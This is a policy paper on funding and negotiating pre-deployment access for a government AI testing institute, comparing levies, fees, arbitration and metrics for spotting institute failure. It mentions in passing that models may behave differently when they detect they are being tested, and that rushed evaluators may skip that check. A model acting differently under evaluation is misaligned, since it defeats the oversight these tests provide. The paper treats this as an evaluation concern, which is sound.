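The FDA may soon get more room to extend its own deadlines. Under the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032, it could postpone a goal date once, by three months, after an inspection found problems at a factory (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). Without that option, an agency waiting for repairs may have to miss its goal or refuse the drug and start another round of review. For generic drugs, Holland & Knight (2026) describe a possible six-month extension that would depend on notice from the applicant. Neither proposal gives the decision to a third party. Most companies would prefer a postponement to a refusal, but an agency that grants its own extensions can also use them to improve its record of meeting deadlines.

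### Paying for agreements or for speed

A government might put part of an AI institute's budget at risk to keep it from wasting time. If the money depends on signing agreements, the institute will get worse terms. In the earlier invented example, making 4 of the institute's 40 units of budget conditional on a deal would give the developer terms worth 2 units more. The damage would be worse if the institute were one agreement short of its target in the last month of the financial year, and a developer that knew the target could wait until then to settle.

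Negotiators who are rewarded for closing deals by a deadline can end up accepting worse terms. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a large business software firm whose commissions rose steeply with the amount sold in a quarter. Salespeople timed their deals to increase their commissions and accepted much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more. The mispricing cost the firm 6% to 8% of its revenue. An institute's staff might be more public-spirited, but a finance ministry would also find poor access terms harder to notice than a low price.

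Tying some of the institute's funding to response times doesn't weaken its bargaining position, as long as it can earn the money without the developer's consent. For example, the government could pay the institute for offering a test date within five working days of a developer's notice, whether or not the developer accepts. The institute could then refuse bad terms without losing that money.

The drug evidence is a reason not to apply the same reward to the test itself. If testers lose money for running past day 30, they have a reason to stop then, even with a third of their tasks undone. They may also drop the slow tasks first, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. An institute that never declares a model safe can't repeat the FDA's mistake of approving too soon, but it can publish a report based on too little testing, which the developer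 then cites as reassurance.

A few changes to the reward would reduce the rush:

- The clock should start only when the testers have working access, and stop while the developer fixes a fault in that access.
- The target should allow some late tests, as the FDA's 90% goal does, so that the hardest models can take longer.
- The penalty should grow by the day. If £3 million, or 5% of a £60 million budget, were at risk, the institute could lose £60,000 for each day of delay instead of the whole sum on the first.
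- As in Gujarat, a second team should repeat a random sample of the tests.

The daily penalty also avoids a problem in the FDA's system, where staff have much less reason to hurry once a review has missed its goal. But any penalty takes money from a body that may be slow because it has too few people. Carpenter and colleagues point out that budget cuts in general can slow an agency down further. A government should find out why tests are late before it withholds money.

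### Final-offer arbitration

If talks fail, an arbitrator can set the terms. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any terms, so negotiators who expect a compromise have a reason to exaggerate their demands. If a developer offers ten days of testing, an institute that asks for 30 might get 20, while one that asks for 40 might get 25. In final-offer arbitration, which the economist Carl Stevens proposed for labour disputes in 1966, the arbitrator has to pick one side's proposal unchanged.

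Exaggerating then becomes risky. Suppose neither side knows how many days the arbitrator considers fair, but both think any number from 10 to 30 is equally likely. The arbitrator picks the proposal closer to that number. If the developer offers 10 days and the institute asks for 30, each wins half the time, and the average result is 20 days. If the institute asks for 40 instead, it wins only when the arbitrator's number is above 25, which happens a quarter of the time, and the average result falls to 17.5 days.

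The two proposals can still be far apart. In this example, 10 and 30 days are each side's best proposal given the other's. The sides settle because both would prefer a certain 20 days to an even chance of 10 or 30, and because a hearing takes time and money. If earlier decisions had shown that arbitrators favour between 18 and 22 days, the best proposals would be 18 and 22.

Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration for players' salaries since 1974. Well over a hundred players are eligible each winter, and usually only about 10 to 20 cases reach a decision. That settlement rate is high, but without a comparison group under another system, we can't tell how much of it is due to final-offer arbitration. Both sides also have detailed statistics and know the salaries of similar players, so they can predict an award fairly well.

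In a laboratory experiment, however, final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. For *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1992), Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues had pairs of people bargain under different rules, with the same uncertainty about what an arbitrator would consider fair. Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitrator and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree.

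American medical billing is a more worrying precedent. Since 2022, insurers and doctors outside their networks have been able to take certain payment disputes to final-offer arbitration. The government received about 335,000 disputes in the first year, nearly 14 times as many as it had predicted. In the first half of 2023, doctors and other providers won roughly three-quarters of the decisions, and a side that expects to win has little reason to settle.

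Arbitration over AI testing would start with few precedents, so the first decisions would be hard to predict. Publishing the reasons for each decision, without trade secrets, would help later negotiators. The arbitrator should also decide each issue separately. If each side submitted a complete agreement, a developer could win with an otherwise generous offer that included a veto over publication. The institute's right to publish and its minimum testing time should not be subject to arbitration.

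Arbitration won't work if a developer can ignore the arbitrator and launch. A law could require arbitration, or a developer could accept it in a general agreement signed before any particular model is at stake. The arbitrator would need to decide within days, and the developer would have to hold the launch until then.

### Backstop powers and public refusals

American drug companies have also fought over access for testing. A company that wants to sell a generic drug needs samples of the original to show that the two are equivalent. Some makers of the originals refused to sell them, often citing safety restrictions on distribution. In May 2018 the FDA published a list of drugs whose makers had drawn complaints about this. Congress evidently thought publicity had not solved the problem, and in December 2019 it passed the CREATES Act, which lets the generic company sue for samples.

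The generic company can generally go to court if the samples have not arrived within 31 days of its request. The court can order the sale and make the other company pay up to the revenue it earned from the drug during the delay. The link to revenue matters because a fixed fine might cost the company less than facing a competitor. A law on access to AI models could likewise take away whatever a developer gained by launching without a deal, which would help the institute negotiate better terms.

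A backstop power can also work without anyone using it. In February 2021 Australia passed a law that let a minister designate a digital platform, which would then have to bargain with news publishers and accept final-offer arbitration if the talks failed. Google and Meta signed more than 30 deals with publishers, and the government designated neither company.

The threat had less effect on a company that could leave. Meta removed news from its Canadian services in 2023 because of a similar law, and in 2024 it said it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers. That December the Australian government proposed a charge that large platforms would owe even if they dropped news, but could reduce by paying publishers. Britain would have the same problem with an AI developer willing to keep a model out of the country.

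The Australian idea could be adapted to a levy on AI developers. In the earlier invented example, a developer that got back 10 units of its levy for signing an access agreement would accept terms worth 5 units more to the institute. The treasury would have to pay the refund. If the institute paid it, signing would cost the institute 10 units and cancel its gain.

A backstop also has to work before the model launches. A court order that takes six months comes too late for a pre-deployment test, although the fear of a large penalty might still have persuaded the developer to allow one. The EU AI Office's fines for refusing access provide this deterrent, which a power to inspect doesn't provide on its own. Any backstop also affects what developers will offer voluntarily, since few will volunteer 30 days of access if the law entitles the institute to ten.

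Publishing refusals is cheaper and needs no new law unless a confidentiality clause forbids it. The notice should state plainly when the institute asked for access, what terms it offered and the date by which the developer had not agreed, with the developer's answer alongside. It should also distinguish companies that refused from those whose own government told them to withhold the model. Otherwise the institute would punish developers for something they can't control. Publicity puts the most pressure on developers that sell to cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals.

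### Standard terms and government purchasing

Standard terms help by shortening the talks, so both sides lose less to delay. British hospitals and drug companies have had a model clinical trial agreement since 2003, and the health authorities expect them to sign it without changes. If the institute offers every developer the same contract, none of them has to worry that a competitor got a better deal, and the institute's few lawyers don't have to start again with each company. But a single contract suits some developers badly, and they may refuse it.

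The institute could fix the terms that protect its findings and negotiate practical ones, such as where the tests take place. It should publish the standard contract so that it can credibly refuse exceptions.

Governments can also refuse to buy models that an institute has not tested. This puts more pressure on developers that earn more from government. In the invented example, losing contracts worth 5 units would lower the developer's no-agreement outcome from 20 to 15 and give the institute another 2.5 units. A company that sells mainly to consumers abroad would lose almost nothing.

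Purchasing conditions are most credible before departments rely on a model. Once thousands of officials use it every day, cutting it off would also hurt the government, and the developer would know that. The condition should therefore apply when a department signs or renews a contract, with exceptions that a minister has to explain in public. It should require only access for testing. Governments also use their buying power for other ends, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic after their dispute over autonomous weapons, and a developer that expects this will be slower to trust an institute linked to government contracts.

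## A worked design and how to tell whether it is failing

The hypothetical institute in this section combines a levy, a multi-year budget and a small penalty for lateness. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a recommendation. The institute cannot compel access, so five developers, A to E, each decide whether it may test their unreleased models.

### Where the money comes from and goes

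The institute costs £100 million a year, slightly more than the £90 million AISI could average to 2030. Of this, £60 million pays for standing capacity: the staff, secure computers and test-building that the institute needs whether or not anyone grants it access. The other £40 million pays for tests, at £8 million per developer.

Standing capacity takes the larger share because testers have to build a test long before they can use it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for measuring whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI said the test "was solved the first time we used it", so the institute now needs a harder one. An institute that started hiring only after a developer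 offered it a model would have had nothing comparable ready.

The five developers owe a levy in proportion to their spending on AI. A pays £40 million, B £25 million, C £20 million, D £10 million and E £5 million. The money goes into a separate fund, so the institute never bills a company it tests. A law fixes the institute's budget for four years. If a developer doesn't pay, the treasury covers the gap and recovers the money later.

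The institute can lose up to £10 million of its budget by missing its own timetable. Each year it publishes deadlines for the steps it controls:

- offering a test date within five working days of a developer's notice;
- starting within two working days of getting access that works;
- sending the developer a draft report within 15 working days of the last test.

The institute keeps the full £10 million if it meets at least 90% of its deadlines and loses £200,000 for each percentage point below that. Time spent waiting for the developer does not count toward the deadlines, and the test has no deadline, so that nobody rushes it. Neither the finding nor the developer's signature affects the payment. A public auditor checks the record.

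Any money the institute loses this way stays in the fund and pays for an outside team to repeat some of the tests. If the fund used it to reduce the levy instead, A would get back 40p of every pound, which would give it a reason to make the institute late.

Two rival designs use the same figures. Under payment per agreement, a yearly fee replaces the levy. Each developer pays what it would have owed under the levy, but only while it has an agreement and provides access. Under the annual vote, taxpayers supply the whole £100 million and the legislature decides every year whether to continue the funding.

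### When the largest developer refuses

If A refuses access for a year under payment per agreement, the institute loses up to £40 million and saves only the £8 million it would have spent testing A's models. The remaining £60 million covers just its standing capacity, so the institute must either stop testing the other four developers' models or cut its staff and equipment by more than half.

The fees do damage even if A never refuses. A knows the institute can't afford to lose it, so it can offer five days of testing instead of 20, or insist on a veto over publication. E has no such power, because its fee is £5 million and its tests cost £8 million, so the institute would be £3 million better off without it. This funding gives the institute a reason to be lenient with the developer that spends the most on AI and strict with the one that spends the least.

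A owes £40 million under the levy and nothing under the annual vote, whether or not it signs. If it refuses, neither institute immediately loses money, and each can spend the spare £8 million on testing A's models after release. But neither gets the pre-deployment test. The levy lets the institute survive a refusal without giving in, but it doesn't give A a reason to sign, because signing wouldn't reduce A's bill.

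### Four shocks

Besides A's refusal, the table covers three other shocks. In the second scenario, a new government arrives at the end of the first year and tries to cut the budget by 30% for the remaining three years. In the third, a foreign government tells A and B to withhold their models for 40 days, about as long as the British dispute of 2026, counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. In the fourth, the institute stalls and meets only 60% of its deadlines for a year.

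| Shock | Levy with four-year budget | Payment per agreement | Taxes with annual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses terms for a year | Loses nothing | Loses up to £40m | Loses nothing at once, but may lose money at the next vote |
| New government wants a 30% cut | Loses nothing if the law stands, or £60m if the legislature changes it after a year | Loses nothing | Loses £90m over three years |
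| Foreign government blocks A and B for 40 days | Loses nothing | Loses about £7m | Loses nothing at once |
| Institute stalls for a year | Loses £6m | Loses nothing until developers stop signing | Loses nothing until legislators notice, then any amount |

Payment per agreement best protects the institute's funding from a hostile government, which can't cut money it doesn't provide. The levy protects it less well, because a government with a secure majority can change the law. In the example, the four-year budget gives the institute one more year of full funding. Cutting a levy saves taxpayers nothing, so ministers looking for savings have little reason to do it. The developers have more reason to want a cut, since a reduction of 30% would save them £30 million a year, £12 million of it for A. Ministers who dislike the institute's work could also replace its director or change its mandate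 without cutting its funding.

The foreign block costs the fee-paid institute only about £7 million because it is short. A and B together pay £65 million a year, so a full-year block would leave the institute with £35 million, too little to fund its standing capacity. A real block may also cover only some models.

The levy has its own weakness here, because the foreign government might object to the charge as well as the tests. If A and B stopped paying, C, D and E would have to pay almost three times as much to fill the gap, and they would probably refuse. The design therefore needs the treasury's guarantee, which could cost taxpayers £65 million in a year. None of the three designs would get the blocked models tested.

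A fee-paid institute that stalls won't necessarily lose customers, because some developers may prefer a slow tester. If the institute misses the launch date, the developer can advertise its signed agreement with the institute without having any findings to answer.

Under the annual vote, the remedy for stalling depends on legislators noticing it, and they get much of their information from the institute. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director that a request for a meeting his committee needed for an inquiry had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). A committee that has to wait that long for a date would struggle to spot slow testing in time to act, though the late reply is not itself evidence that AISI tests slowly.

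The fixed four-year budget could also fall behind the cost of testing, a problem that none of these shocks shows. If the cost of the same amount of testing rose by 25% a year, work that cost £40 million in the first year would cost £78 million in the fourth, and the budget would cover about half of it. That growth rate is a guess, but AISI said after the Zero Energy test that it had no evidence of cyber progress slowing. An annual vote could respond faster. The four-year law could gain some of that flexibility by letting the legislature add money halfway through with an ordinary vote, while still requiring a new law to cut the budget.

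### Warning signs

An institute can receive all its money on time and still do its job badly. Publishing six measures every year would help outsiders tell whether this is happening.

| Measure | Worrying change | What it might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Days from request to access | Longer waits, especially at one developer | The developer is stalling, or the institute asks for too much or too vaguely |
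| Share of major releases tested beforehand | A fall | A weaker bargaining position, too few testers or a foreign block |
| Findings withheld at a developer's request | A rise, or missing reasons | Developers are editing the reports |
| Largest payer's share of income | A rise above 40% | The institute depends more on one company |
| Staff moving to tested companies | Testers leave for a company soon after testing its models | Leniency towards a future employer, or low pay |
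| Agreements refused by either side | More refusals by developers, or none by the institute | Unrealistic terms, or an institute that accepts anything |

The average number of days from request to access leaves out requests that nobody has granted. If three developers give access after 5, 10 and 15 days, the average is 10 days even if a fourth request has been open for 90. The institute should therefore list its open requests and how long each has been open.

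Access can also come too late to matter. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic had already launched the model's successor by then.

Getting access quickly is of little use if the time for testing is also short. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. The quality of access also matters, and waiting times don't measure it. After the Hugging Face breach, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days inside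 OpenAI investigating what its agents had done, but they could not query the model involved.

Calculating the **share of major releases tested beforehand** requires a list of releases and a list of tests, and Britain has no complete public list of tests. The government's count of over 30 tested models combines tests before and after release, according to a written answer from October 2025 on Westminster Brief. Narayan, now the AI minister, was asked in January 2026 whether AISI had received the latest models from four named developers. He replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models it could access, according to another answer on Westminster Brief.

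Five models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched in September 2026 illustrate how large the uncertainty can be. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but did not get Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* recounts that the other three, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out on 22 September, just before the White House's request became public. The share of the five that AISI tested before release could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how many of those three it tested in advance.

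The institute can also improve its score by choosing which releases count as major. AISI's director told MPs that its relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reported. Testing those models first is reasonable, but an institute could leave out any model it had failed to get by saying it wasn't such a jump. The auditor should settle the list of major releases before anyone knows which ones the institute will test.

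The version that evaluators test may not be the one that customers use. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes outside safety tests of an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The outside groups did not test the final version or any of the smaller Flash models. Later updates create the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a review of how outsiders assess AI companies, found that companies often update their systems without giving outside assessors new access.

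**Findings withheld at a developer's request.** A count of zero could mean that developers asked for nothing, or that the institute's staff left out whatever they expected a developer to dislike. To tell the difference, the institute could number its findings and give the auditor the list before the developer sees a draft. The institute would then have to explain any finding missing from the final report.

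Counting material redactions and unpublished tests is more informative than counting deleted passages, since a report on biological weapons should leave out a good deal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. Whole reports can also go unpublished, so the reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes an entry for restrictions on publication and for the risk that some tests go unreported.

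**Largest payer's share of income.** *Frontier AI Auditing* blames the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company, partly on auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. A share of 40% would be alarming in an audit firm, but less so under a levy, because A can't withdraw its payment. The share may also rise for innocent reasons, such as A spending more on AI while its competitors spend less.

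The accounts can also understate A's influence. Suppose A gives the institute free use of its models, worth £20 million a year. A then supplies half of the institute's resources, £60 million of £120 million, but the levy accounts still show 40%. The measure should include gifts in kind at their market price. It should also show the largest companies' combined share, since A, B and C pay 85% of the levy and may want the same thing from a minister.

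The number of staff who move to tested companies is hard to interpret in a small institute. If five testers leave for developers one year and eight the next, the increase may be chance, or one company may have hired more people that year. The timing of each move matters more than the total, because a tester who negotiates a job with a company while testing its model has an obvious conflict of interest.

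The measure should also cover board members, advisers and the officials who set the institute's budget, because counting only the institute's own staff would miss important people. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, chair of the British research funding agency ARIA, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The government reportedly decided at first that he could keep both posts while stepping back from ARIA business that involved the company, but he resigned from ARIA within days. MPs asked ministers what checks they had made and whether they would review the rules on such moves (Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026)). Clifford was not on AISI's staff, so counting its leavers would have missed him.

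Recruits from AI developers also need attention. Koivula and Tlaie warn that these testers may still own shares in their old employer that they can't yet sell. Such a tester could lose money if a report hurt that company, but wouldn't appear in the figures for leavers while they stayed at the institute, which could be years.

**Agreements refused by either side.** It is often unclear who refused. On 9 September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. About two weeks later, the White House's request became public, and the refusal then looked at least partly like a foreign government's decision. An institute that had published a count of refusals in mid-September might have blamed the wrong party. Institutes should separately record developers' refusals, governments' blocks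 and cases where the reason is unknown.

The problem is older than that dispute. In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, and asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). Few refusals since then wouldn't prove that access had improved, because an institute can avoid refusals by asking only for what developers already want to give.

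An institute that had given in to the developers could score well on nearly all of these measures. It would get quick access to most major models, withhold few findings because it looked for few, and never refuse an agreement. It would have less control over a seventh measure, the number of serious faults that other people discover within 90 days of release in models the institute had already tested. Popular models attract more outside scrutiny, so the auditor should compare models with similar numbers of users. The auditor should also check each fault against the institute's numbered findings, since testers may have found it before launch and told only the developer.
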